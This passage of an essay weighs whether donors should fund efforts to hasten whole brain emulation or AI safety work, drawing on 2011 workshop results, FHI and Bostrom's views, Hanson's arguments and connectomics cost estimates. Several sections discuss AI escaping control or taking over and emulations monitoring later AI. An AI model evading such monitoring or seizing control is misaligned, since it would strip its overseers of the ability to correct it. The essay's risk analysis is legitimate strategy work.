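The formula also treats all the money in a field as interchangeable. But a dollar added to the Human Brain Project might have paid for something unrelated to emulation, while a donor who gave directly to a laboratory could have funded a particular piece of scanning work. Comparing fields by their total budgets is therefore most useful to a donor who has no better information about what a specific grant would buy.

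### Which spending to count

The result depends above all on which spending goes into S, and V has to describe the same field as S. Neuroscience as a whole received billions of dollars a year. Including all of that in S but only emulation in V would make emulation look hopeless, because it would compare the costs of a large field with the benefits of a small part of it. A proportional increase in all neuroscience would bring medical benefits as well as progress towards emulation, so its V would be correspondingly large.

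The commenter who cited Blue Brain came close to this mistake. Blue Brain's budget was a reasonable measure of spending on brain simulation, but the project wasn't trying to copy a particular person's brain. Counting only spending aimed specifically at emulation would give a far lower threshold, which is the basis of the argument for small, targeted grants.

The figure for AI safety is also open to question. In a 2011 interview, Luke Muehlhauser, a new researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed which fields mattered to Friendly AI. He began with cognitive neuroscience, because researchers who knew how brains represent value would have a better idea of what goals an AI should have. On that account, some of the publicly funded neuroscience that supposedly made emulation less neglected was already contributing to AI safety too. If that research received $2 million a year, counting it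 would double S for AI safety in the worked example and halve the threshold to 32.5.

A donor could instead treat the study of emulation's safety as its own category. According to the thread, almost nobody outside the two institutes worked on this, so its S was lower than that of either alternative. Low spending would then be a reason to pay people like Shulman and Salamon to study emulation, which is close to what the Singularity Institute did. The argument from neglectedness therefore didn't simply favor AI over emulation. V might have been low as well, though, so the argument doesn't show that the work was valuable.

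### Reasons the organisations gave

The Singularity Institute explained its choice most directly in the same interview (MIRI, September 2011). Asked why the institute focused on AI instead of human intelligence enhancement or emulation, Muehlhauser replied that it was very interested in emulation. He said one reason to concentrate on AI "for the moment" was that Friendly AI theory had dozens of open problems that people could work on immediately, without the vast computing resources that emulation required. He also mentioned that many researchers expected AI to arrive first, but warned that such predictions are difficult.

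Muehlhauser's reason was about cost and tractability. He did not say that neuroscience already had enough money or that other funders would take care of emulation. His answer puzzled some LessWrong readers. One objected that the emulation work available at the time did not need enormous computers, and had a point, since the areas Sandberg and Bostrom thought most in need of support were mainly about preparing and scanning tissue. Another reader took him to mean that a small non-profit couldn't spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a supercomputer. The institute had just raised $250,000 in its summer fundraising drive, so even on this reading his reason was about what it could afford.

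In her talk on emulation, Salamon said that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that a funder could increase its research funding. She concluded that accelerating emulation was "at least worth investigating". Her doubts were about neuromorphic AI, and she did not suggest that computational neuroscience already had too much money for a donor to make a difference.

Tallinn came closer to arguing from neglectedness. He knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how he counted, and said the world needed many more. But he was comparing that number with how many groups the problem deserved, not with the number of neuroscientists. He also thought the Singularity Institute's work might be relevant to emulation, since people would still have to control a mind more capable than their own. A donor who agreed would be partly preparing for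 emulation by giving to the institute.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained MIRI's plans to Karnofsky and two other critics, in a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling Friendly AI on its own and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to do the work itself. He was arguing that the problem was neglected, which would justify working on Friendly AI however well funded neuroscience was. He did not compare the two fields.

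Muehlhauser had decided at the beginning of 2013 that MIRI should move from strategy to technical research. He told Karnofsky that this was partly because MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will", but "largely about other things". He thought some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build the systems, and that technical work attracted more talented people and interested more academics. He added that FHI and other groups had taken over the strategy research and community-building that MIRI used to do. So he did consider what others were already doing, but he was comparing areas within AI safety. The European Commission announced that it had chosen the Human Brain Project in about the same month as he made his decision, but he did not list this among his reasons.

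There is less evidence about Bostrom. Shulman's comment shows that people at FHI would probably have preferred emulation to come first, but it is about the order of the technologies, not money. Bostrom does not seem to have said in these years that neuroscience was too well funded for a small donor to bother with.

FHI published a more explicit version of the theory several years after the choices it might seem to explain. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) recommended early work on existential risks partly because he expected extra work to have diminishing returns and more people to join in future. Sandberg recalled in 2024 that FHI looked for work where its marginal benefit was greatest, but he was describing its topics in general. Both sources make it plausible that people at FHI had been thinking this way earlier, but neither shows that they applied the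 reasoning to emulation and rejected emulation because of it.

Neglectedness was therefore at most one reason among several, and it was poorly documented. Only a forum commenter, who was not speaking for either institute, explicitly gave it as a reason to prefer Friendly AI to emulation. The institutes' people more often mentioned cost, tractability and the uncertain effects of the research, and some of their readers thought emulation would arrive too late to matter. Participants in a 2011 workshop opposed hastening emulation mainly because they feared that neuromorphic AI would arrive first. That fear would be a reason not to fund emulation even if neuroscience had no money at all.

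## The view that hastening emulation would do harm

A donor who expects money for emulation to speed up neuromorphic AI as well has to work out whether a grant would help or harm before estimating how much. In 2010, Shulman reported that people at the Singularity Institute would probably prefer emulation to arrive before de novo AI, but in 2011 most of the institute's staff tentatively came to oppose hastening emulation.

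### Inputs that emulation shares with neuromorphic AI

Salamon gave her talk on emulation at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI (2014) released the transcript and credited the work to her and Shulman. She described the present as an unstable state that would eventually give way to one of four stable ones: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion or an uncontrolled one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used "intelligence explosion" to mean a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

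Emulation would be another unstable state, so Salamon asked whether passing through it would make a controlled explosion more likely, and thought it probably would. In her abstract, she argued that emulations running at high speed and in many copies could monitor later, less humanlike AI more closely. They would also do far more research thinking per unit of computing power, so AI designers would have less reason to substitute brute force for understanding.

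Salamon was much less sure that anyone could make emulation come first, because the inputs that speed it up also speed up neuromorphic AI. She thought computing hardware was "hard to budge", but that some efforts to automate brain imaging were already succeeding and that a funder could pay for more computational neuroscience. She did not say whether emulation or neuromorphic AI would gain more from this, or by how much.

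Her worry is more serious if emulation has a limiting input. Suppose that input is scanning, and a donor funds computational neuroscience. The grant would not make emulation arrive sooner, but it might hasten neuromorphic AI, whose builders might need only one good idea about how the cortex learns and no brain scans. In this case, funding machines that slice and photograph brain tissue would be safer, since it would bring emulation forward and give AI engineers little they could use directly.

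Some researchers already wanted to move ideas from neuroscience into AI. The programme of a conference that FHI (2011) held that January included a talk by Demis Hassabis on using neuroscience and machine learning to build AGI. Hassabis was then a neuroscientist at University College London and went on to lead Google DeepMind. Later on the afternoon of his talk, Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes emulation, spoke about minds that could run on something other than a brain, and Yudkowsky spoke about Friendly AI.

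### How leverage multiplies harm as well as benefit

Suppose a grant brings emulation forward by x months and neuromorphic AI forward by y months. Each month gained by emulation raises the chance of a good outcome by v percentage points, and each month gained by neuromorphic AI lowers it by h points. The grant then changes the chance of a good outcome by

ΔP = v × x − h × y.

Let v be 0.02 and h be 0.04, so that a month's progress towards neuromorphic AI does twice as much harm as a month's progress towards emulation does good. These numbers are invented. The table gives ΔP in percentage points.

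| Months gained by emulation | Neuromorphic AI gains a quarter as many | Neuromorphic AI gains half as many | Neuromorphic AI gains the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 10 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |

A donor who finds a laboratory five times as productive moves from the upper row to the lower one. This multiplies the gain or loss by five but can't turn a loss into a gain. The donor can do that only with research that helps neuromorphic AI less, or a reason to think h is lower. The grant breaks even when y/x equals v/h, which here is one half.

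Faster progress may also leave people less time to prepare. If the first superintelligent machine of any kind arrives z months sooner, and each lost month of preparation costs c points, then

ΔP = v × x − h × y − c × z.

v and h measure only the effects of changing which technology arrives first. If a donor thinks those effects cancel out, as in the middle column, only c × z remains, which is a loss if the grant hastens superintelligence at all. The 2011 workshop reached its conclusion in roughly this way.

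### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit, and Salamon and Muehlhauser published a short report on it in 2012. Muehlhauser said that most of the institute's staff and a few others had spent more than ten hours discussing whether to hasten emulation. Salamon and Muehlhauser described the exercise as an expert elicitation, in which organisers collect and combine the judgements of people they consider well informed.

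Readers quoted the workshop's main results in a LessWrong discussion, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Participants estimated a roughly 14% chance of a "win" for humanity if de novo AI came first, whether or not that AI was a Friendly AI. One reader thought even this was too optimistic and wondered whether the participants had counted partial wins, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and little else.

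Emulation would only have to offer better odds than 14% to be preferable. The participants still advised against hastening it, so they must have expected the attempt to have other effects.

According to the report, timelines were the most important tiebreaker. Work on emulation-related technologies would, if anything, lead to superintelligence sooner, and all else being equal, an earlier date seemed to reduce the chance of a win. The group's "current collective best guess" was that humanity should not accelerate these technologies. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged "many shortcomings" in the design of the elicitation and said the guess reflected only the considerations evaluated so far.

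Timelines are a reason to slow down almost any route to superintelligence. A commenter in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* asked whether the same argument implied that humanity should not accelerate de novo AI. The respondent said it did, and that this was already one of the institute's key recommendations. The commenter then suggested that some topics within emulation might still be worth accelerating, just as the institute worked on decision theory without wanting faster AI in general, and the respondent agreed. This exception matters a lot for a small donor, who can choose a single project that emulation needs and neuromorphic AI does not. The commenter, who had mostly stopped working on decision theory for fear of helping dangerous AI, guessed that emulation offered more projects of this kind than Friendly AI did.

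Another reader did not see why neuromorphic AI should come before emulation. The reader accepted that researchers would be able to simulate neurons first, but thought that getting from simulated neurons to intelligence might be as hard as getting there from transistors. Someone replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for producing intelligence, that the brain shows how to connect them, and that some of its subsystems are simple enough to simulate long before the whole. This is reasonable, but it only shows that neurons are a better starting point than transistors, not that the remaining work is easier than scanning a brain.

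Commenters also disagreed about what emulation would achieve. One argued that it would speed up work on dangerous AI as much as work on Friendly AI, so it would improve the odds only if Friendly AI researchers controlled most of the emulations. Another thought it would at least make the contest fairer. Friendly AI researchers had the harder problem, so they would need a large advantage in people and computers before emulation, but a small lead might be enough afterwards. A group that dominated emulation would also have no strong reason to rush towards AI. The first commenter replied that "natural stupidity" might still make such a group rush.

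A LessWrong user noticed that none of the listed participants seemed to be an academic neuroscientist. This is a serious weakness, because the size of the spillover depends on how easily an engineer could turn partial knowledge of the brain into a working AI. Most of the participants also worked for the same small organisation and had discussed these questions with one another for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent experts. The economist Robin Hanson concluded instead that people should hasten emulation.

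### Divided opinion at FHI

In a LessWrong thread about whether to lobby over the Human Brain Project, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, wrote that FHI's position was "by no means uniform". He said his colleagues disagreed about whether emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI, whether emulation would make Friendly AI more likely, and whether humanity was more likely to survive if emulation came before AI or after it.

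Armstrong thought that successful emulation would make Friendly AI tremendously easier. Designers could tell the AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would advise after a thousand subjective years of thought, so they wouldn't have to write down human values directly. An emulation could also think as fast as the AI, which would make it harder for the AI to escape control. Both advantages require a working emulation, so they increase v in the formula without reducing h.

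He also reported that people at FHI who knew the most neurobiology generally thought it would be hard to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation, while those who knew the least thought it would be easiest. If the experts were right, the workshop may have overestimated the spillover, especially if no neuroscientists took part. But neurobiologists may overestimate how much biological detail an AI engineer needs. Anyone impressed by the brain's complexity should also expect emulation to take longer, which gives neuromorphic AI more time to arrive first.

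Armstrong estimated, in an email to the user who had asked about FHI's position, that these opinions amounted to a weak consensus in favour of emulation. The user compared this with the weak consensus against it at the Singularity Institute's workshop and saw no strong case for trying to shift the odds either way. The two groups had talked to each other a great deal and still disagreed.

The same user posted an update in May 2014 after speaking to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's academic project manager. According to the user, Snyder-Beattie described a widespread consensus at FHI that progress on all artificial intelligence should be slowed, and said that FHI thought emulations could be less safe than intelligences built mathematically. Someone could want to slow all AI and still prefer that emulation come first, but doubting that emulations are safer departs from Armstrong's view. FHI may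 have changed its mind, or the two men may have spoken to different colleagues. Both summaries are informal, and Snyder-Beattie's is second-hand.

### Bostrom's assessment

Soon after publishing *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explained in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* why he disliked the neuromorphic approach. He preferred a mathematical approach that works from first principles, because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. He compared the neuromorphic approach to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He also objected to relying on huge amounts of computing power, because that too could succeed without much understanding.

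Bostrom expected emulation research to produce its riskier results first. He thought it would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced any emulations. The first emulations would probably be crude, with distorted, only partly human minds. Later, a very faithful scan might preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality. On this account, a funder who pays for the early stages can't be sure that anyone will reach the last and safest one.

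In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also questioned whether a successful emulation would be as safe as its supporters hoped. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, summarised the argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 27*. People would understand emulations better than AI at first, but they would know less about modified emulations, and designers can make AI understandable. Emulations might inherit human values, but they could be good enough to do profitable work before they were accurate enough to preserve those values, and humans are often not very nice. The transition might also be slower and easier to control, but Bostrom worried that a slow transition would make many competing powers more likely to emerge, which he considered bad.

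His other main concern was that humanity would have to survive two transitions, because emulations might later create de novo AI. If the chance of getting through the arrival of emulation is s₁, and the chance of then getting through the arrival of AI is s₂, the chance of a good outcome is

e = s₁ × s₂.

Suppose that emulation has an 80% chance of arriving safely (s₁), that AI arriving after it has a 50% chance of going well (s₂), and that AI has a 45% chance of going well if it comes first. Emulation is then much safer than AI and makes AI a little safer, but the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first (e) is only 40%, because both arrivals must go well. If emulations raised s₂ to 60%, e would be 48% and emulation would be the better route. These percentages are illustrations, but they show why the informal 2009 poll that favoured emulation could not settle whether to hasten it.

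Bostrom gave several reasons why s₂ might be higher after emulation. Emulated people would already be numerous and fast when AI arrived, so the change would be less explosive, and they might be clever enough to control it better. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its overall effect was unclear once he included the second.

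He thought promoting emulation looked better to people who doubted that humans could solve the AI control problem, or who worried less about neuromorphic AI and the second transition. It also looked better if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time. This last condition matters most for a small donor, because a few months' progress can change which technology comes first only if the two dates are close.

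People who give extra weight to those already alive have another reason to favor speed, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying this century. Grace doubted that an emulation transition would be slower, since emulation might improve unusually abruptly. In *Superintelligence 27*, she also warned against brittle arguments, and Bostrom's conclusion depends on many uncertain steps.

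### The case against partial emulations

A more recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, written after the 2025 State of Brain Emulation report, makes a stronger case against emulation research. Its author thinks a faithful emulation of a person would probably be worth the risk, because that person might be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI. In the author's view, solving almost all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because AI developers would find uses for the partial results sooner than anyone else.

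The author calls these results partial brain emulations. One might be a very accurate model of a single neuron over a long period, or a method for copying a small piece of cortex. Partial emulations are hard to avoid because some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others. The author expects a long series of noisy and incomplete results, though a project could conceivably spend years building a scanner, learn nothing about the brain in the meantime and then get all the data at once.

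A project could try to keep its results secret, but people who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and knowing that something is possible helps competitors do it. It could also try to copy the brain without understanding it. The author replies that researchers would still need to test small models along the way, and that any tool that could copy a whole brain could copy a useful piece of one much earlier. Researchers might fill the gaps in their knowledge by training parts of the model with machine learning. This would probably make the model more capable without making it more human, which would undermine the main reason for expecting an emulation to be safe.

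Another proposal is to model the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes that allow it to learn. The author replies that such a model might resemble a person for a minute but could not form new concepts or long-term memories, and would be about as useful as a current language model. This is a good argument against the proposal, but if it is right, many partial emulations may give AI developers nothing they don't already have, and the danger would come mainly from discovering how the brain learns. Citing a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, the author accepts that connectomics may be helpful overall, because mapping the brain's connections need not reveal its learning algorithm.

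If this is right, the kind of research a donor funds matters more than whether the donor calls it emulation. Funding work on tracing neurons could be safe, while funding models of how synapses change over several hours could be dangerous. A complete emulation needs both, so a donor who pays only for the safe part is relying on somebody else to do the dangerous part, or on nobody doing it until the rest is ready.

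The author, who does not claim expertise in neuroscience, expects ordinary neuroscience to produce few dangerous partial emulations any time soon and is more worried about projects that aim at emulation directly. This could turn one advantage of a small, targeted grant into a drawback. If only 1% of a large public programme is relevant to emulation, a donor who pays only for relevant work gets far more progress per dollar than the programme does, but may get far more spillover too.

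The case against hastening emulation depends on how likely a project is to finish. If completing emulation would do ten times as much good as the partial results would do harm, a project would need more than a 10% chance of completing it to do more good than harm in expectation. The author thinks full emulation is so difficult that most projects would stop partway. Someone more optimistic about finishing, or who expected others to discover the brain's learning algorithm anyway, could accept the author's whole account of partial emulations and still fund the work. The author partly agrees, because an emulation project would have less left to reveal once another group had found the dangerous algorithms.

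### AI built without connectomes

Developers have built today's leading AI systems by training artificial neural networks on very large amounts of data, without copying any brain's wiring. Even the researchers who met for a workshop in August 2025, who want to bring neuroscience and AI together, described the two fields as only loosely connected. A large part of the worry in 2011 was that brain research would be the quickest way to powerful AI, and this evidence weakens that prediction.

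It also changes what neuromorphic AI would replace. Bostrom objected to neuromorphic AI because he hoped for an alternative that its designers understood deeply. Developers can't explain in detail how current systems work, so an AI with more ideas from the brain might not be much harder to understand. Current systems arguably already meet part of the definition of neuromorphic AI, since they use neural networks, reinforcement learning and hierarchical structure, all of which Bostrom listed as things people knew about the brain. In the formula, h is therefore probably smaller than the workshop would have assumed.

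The Effective Altruism Forum essay agrees that few ideas have moved from neuroscience into AI, but attributes this to emulation research not having got very far. That explanation is hard to test, because a field that has discovered little has little to pass on, whether or not its later discoveries would be dangerous. People are trying to make the transfer happen. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect brain data to help find the brain's "core algorithm". The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) describes a workshop on how neuromorphic computing and AI models based on neuroscience could put brain data to practical use. The Initiative now openly encourages some of the spillover that safety-motivated funders feared, though it also hopes to improve brain health.

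Some people interested in AI safety count the spillover as a benefit. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* page, which announces a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, emulation and AGI, lists insights into building more human-like AGI among the ways neurotechnology might help with the threat from AGI. If a more human-like AI would be safer than the systems companies are already building, h could be negative and the spillover would be a reason to give. Whether it would be safer depends on which features of the brain engineers copy. A learning rule taken from the brain could make AI more efficient without giving it any human values.

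Faster progress in AI has also revived interest in hastening emulation. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) page describes the old concern that emulation neuroscience might advance AGI without helping safety, and notes that no consensus developed. The institute's announcement of its *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) reports that shorter AGI timelines had led some people to ask whether they could speed up neurotechnology significantly, so that human-aligned software based on brains would exist in time to reduce the risk from unaligned AI.

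Shorter AI timelines reduce the expected harm of a small grant, because large companies will probably have more influence on when powerful AI arrives than anything a neuroscience laboratory discovers. They also reduce the expected benefit. If de novo AI is five years away and emulation is thirty, bringing emulation forward by ten months still leaves de novo AI arriving first. Emulation would have to be brought forward by more than twenty-five years to arrive first, and a programme large enough to attempt that would have to discover quickly how the brain learns, which is the knowledge most likely to help the AI developers it was trying to overtake.

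## The view that small, targeted sums could and should hasten emulation

Neuroscience is well funded, but very little of the money goes to people who are trying to emulate a brain. A million dollars is negligible for neuroscience as a whole but may be several per cent of annual world spending on emulation. People who want emulation sooner conclude that a small donor can make a large difference by funding the right work. Their case also requires that sooner be better, and Robin Hanson gave several reasons to think it is.

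### Hanson's ranking of the inputs

Hanson expected emulations, which he called "ems", to change the world about as much as farming or industry had. In 2011, in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asked whether people should try to hurry the technologies that emulation needs, and discussed seven considerations. Some favour delay. For example, people who want to learn how to control AI before anyone builds it will want to slow most related technology, including emulation. Others favour speed, partly because emulations would make civilisation richer sooner, and Hanson thought a richer civilisation was harder to wipe out. Also, if nobody can prove in advance that an AI is safe, people will have to control it while it runs, and emulated people might be numerous and fast enough to do so. He was also confident that emulated lives would be worth living, so he counted them as a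 benefit in themselves.

Hanson gave the most weight to the order in which the inputs arrive. During the transition, civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or to somebody seizing power. He thought the transition would be least disruptive if computing power matured last, and most disruptive if the modelling of brain cells did, probably because computers get cheaper gradually. If computing power matures last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and people will have some time to get used to them. If brain cell modelling matures last, computers may already be cheap enough to run huge numbers of emulations when somebody develops a good model of a neuron.

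Hanson therefore wanted to speed up cell modelling most and scanning to a lesser extent, and he weakly favoured delaying computing. A small donor can't affect computing, so cell modelling is the practical part of his advice. A grant for it would bring emulation forward only if cell modelling would otherwise be the last of the three to be ready. If computing is already going to be last, the grant only makes that more certain.

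Since 2011, computing has moved ahead of the other inputs, as Hanson feared. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A donor who accepts Hanson's argument therefore has more reason to fund cell modelling now than in 2011.

But cell modelling is also the input most likely to help neuromorphic AI. Hanson gave little weight to this because he thought it pretty unlikely that a single machine would suddenly take over the world. Most safety-motivated funders took that possibility much more seriously. Someone who shares their worry could accept the rest of his post and still put scanning first.

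### Koene, Sandberg and the Carboncopies workshop

Sandberg and Bostrom had already identified parts of emulation research with few other backers. Koene, the neuroscientist who had spoken at FHI's 2011 conference, founded the Carboncopies Foundation for donors who wanted to support such work. The foundation is an American non-profit that specialises in emulation. In its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), it asks for donations to buy hardware and software for detailed brain models.

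The foundation held a workshop on emulation and AI safety in March 2019. Wiley (2019), one of the foundation's board members, summarised it in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Koene initially worried that emulation research might reveal the insight that makes superintelligent AI possible. After discussing it, he and Sandberg concluded that the research would not necessarily help AI developers very much. Wiley suggested that this is because people building an emulation have to reproduce what neurons do at a low level, but don't have to explain the brain's algorithms. This argument applies Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, that emulating the brain is a smaller task than understanding it, to safety. The argument is weaker if researchers have to test partial models along the way.

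Two other guests were less enthusiastic about the benefits. Tallinn doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI, and compared this to keeping horses competitive with cars. He also worried that an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AGI conference series, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered AI to do better. Tallinn's doubts matter more for funding, since he was the kind of donor who might have paid for this work.

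### How much money bears on emulation

Emulation has no budget line of its own, so any total is a guess. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post written with help from an AI model, puts spending specific to emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The number of researchers suggests a similar or slightly higher figure. Zanichelli and colleagues put that number at no more than 500, or about 5,000 if overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. If each of the 500 cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $50 million. They write that in such a small community "every individual contributor's presence or absence can profoundly shape the field's trajectory", though they were also hoping to recruit people.

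The LessWrong post is less reliable on funding for neuroscience as a whole. It puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, but the American BRAIN Initiative alone had grown to $680 million by 2023, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. The post's estimate for emulation could still be right, but it deserves some caution.

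Connectomics programmes have more money than the groups that name emulation as their goal. In 2016 the American government began MICrONS, a $100 million project to scan one cubic millimetre of mouse brain (Zimmer, *New York Times*, 2025). Its sponsor was IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. The map, published in April 2025, contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). The researchers had also recorded the brain's activity while the mouse watched video clips. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, doing this for a whole mouse brain would cost around $45 billion.

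The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a larger programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023. NINDS, the NIH's neurological institute, projected $150 million over five years for the first 11 grants. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Researchers at Harvard, Google and HHMI Janelia have recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain, work that has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Adding the $30 million a year for BRAIN CONNECTS to about $20 million a year for emulation itself gives roughly $50 million a year, although a few laboratories may be counted in both figures.

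In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew some of this public money by cancelling two BRAIN CONNECTS grants to teams led from Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The grants had provided $3.3 million and $1.1 million the year before. The teams had planned to image ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the volume in MICrONS. Many foundations could have afforded to replace the money, but it is hard to judge how much difference this would have made. Harvard had promised to cover up to 80% of researchers' lost grants until June 2026, so part of the donation might only have saved the university money.

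The programme itself has not ended. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a BRAIN CONNECTS grant to the Allen Institute from August 2025 that has since grown from $1.9 million to $4.3 million. In May 2026 the NIH issued a new call for proposals, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, in which it still expected the programme to last ten years. It intends to commit $10 million in the first year to three to six new projects. A private donor giving $2 million a year would add a fifth to that first-year sum.

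The BRAIN Initiative's overall budget has been much less steady. It fell to $321 million in fiscal 2025 and rose to $429 million for 2026, as Cummings (2026) reported in *BRAIN Initiative Surges 33% to $429M as Cures Act Funding Kicks In*. In a letter asking Congress for $468 million, the Caregiver Action Network (2026) warned that if discretionary funding stays flat, the budget will be cut by $195 million in 2027, which would leave about $234 million, a third of the 2023 level.

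### What the next steps would cost

Mapping has become much cheaper per neuron. Schons puts the cost of the original worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million for the whole animal. Recent projects on small organisms cost around $100 per neuron, and at that price mapping the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons would cost $14 million. Mouse neurons are bigger and more complicated, so checking the computer's tracing of one can take a person 40 hours or more, compared with less than half an hour for a fly neuron. Schons estimates that this checking, called proofreading, costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

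A billion-dollar budget would cover a mouse connectome at about $10 per neuron and a human one at about $0.01. To reach those levels, the cost per neuron has to fall a hundredfold for the mouse and a hundred-thousandfold for the human. Between 1986 and about 2024 it fell 165-fold for small animals, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, the mouse connectome would take more than thirty years to become affordable and the human one more than eighty. Anyone who expects a mouse connectome soon is assuming that new methods will make costs fall much faster than before.

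In 2023 the British charity Wellcome published a detailed estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse connectome. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, divides the estimate into $300 million for electron microscope imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Payne states that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost. That is true at the top of Wellcome's range, but at the bottom proofreading is about 86% of the cost, and removing it would make the map only seven times cheaper.

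Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that philanthropists fund to make connectomics cheaper. Convergent Research, which starts such organisations, says E11 began in 2021. E11's method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which acts as a coloured barcode, and then swells the tissue so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Software can use the colours to tell neighbouring neurons apart, which should leave people fewer errors to correct. Payne also expects imaging to cost a tenth as much as with electron microscopes, and tracing to cost between a tenth and a hundredth of Wellcome's figure. He predicts that the total cost will fall at least a hundredfold in five years, to between $80 million and $220 million on Wellcome's numbers. He thinks mapping each mouse after the first might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps only $10 million.

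Google has worked on the same bottleneck with PATHFINDER, a program that judges whether a traced neuron has a realistic shape. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If this held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate of the proofreading cost would fall to between $90 million and $260 million.

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a 2025 proposal from the American think tank IFP, is even more optimistic. It proposes that Congress spend $150 million over five years to map the brains of two mice, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, an average of $30 million per brain.

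| Next step | Estimated cost | Source | Interest in the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another fly connectome | a few hundred thousand dollars if proofreading is nearly automatic | Schons | led a report that calls for more funding |
| Emulation of a brain with under a million neurons | about $100 million | Schons | as above |
| First mouse connectome, 2023 methods | $8 billion to $22 billion | Wellcome's costing, as Payne divides it | Wellcome is a funder |
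| First mouse connectome, new methods | $100 million to a few hundred million | Schons | as above |
| First mouse connectome, new methods | about $80 million to $220 million | Payne's prediction applied to Wellcome's costing | works at E11 Bio |
| Small-mammal connectome, one of five | $30 million | IFP | one author leads E11 Bio, the other co-founded Convergent Research |
| First human connectome | about $100 billion | Schons | as above |

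The low estimates for the mouse come from people who would receive some of the money or who work closely with those who would. These people are also not very independent of each other, since Schons thanks Payne and Convergent Research's co-founder Adam Marblestone in his acknowledgements. The 2025 report's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, discloses that Schons's company administered its funds and that another author, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems. They also know the technology better than almost anyone else, so their estimates shouldn't be ignored. But nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and a donor should probably expect the first map to cost more than its promoters say.

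Estimates for a human brain vary even more. The LessWrong post estimates that scanning one, excluding proofreading, would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes but about $4 billion with swollen tissue and faster light microscopes. Nobody has yet combined swollen tissue and these microscopes in this way.

A connectome is also only part of an emulation. Schons guesses optimistically that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost a billion dollars and the first human one tens of billions, and he thinks the mouse could easily cost ten times more. Researchers would probably combine data from many animals or people, so he expects the first emulations to be generic, without any individual's memories. The people who hoped emulation would be safe wanted to copy someone they trusted, which would require more work.

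### How the safety argument has changed

Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to limit the risks of advanced AI. He is now less sure that it would help, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more emphasis on science and medicine. The IFP proposal is still about AI safety, but its authors want brain maps for a different reason than Hanson or Salamon. They hope to find the circuits that make mammals bond, care for their young and control their impulses, and then build similar drives into AI systems. This would not require emulating a person, and the results could arrive decades before a human emulation.

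A donor who fears neuromorphic AI would find this hard to support, because the plan is to deliberately pass ideas from the brain to AI developers. Payne likewise lists "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems" among the benefits of a mouse connectome, and mentions AI that learns continually and uses less energy. Continual learning is one of the abilities whose discovery most worried critics of partial emulations. A donor therefore can't assume that a laboratory doing what looks like emulation research wants to keep its work away from AI.

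### Comparing AI safety with emulation itself

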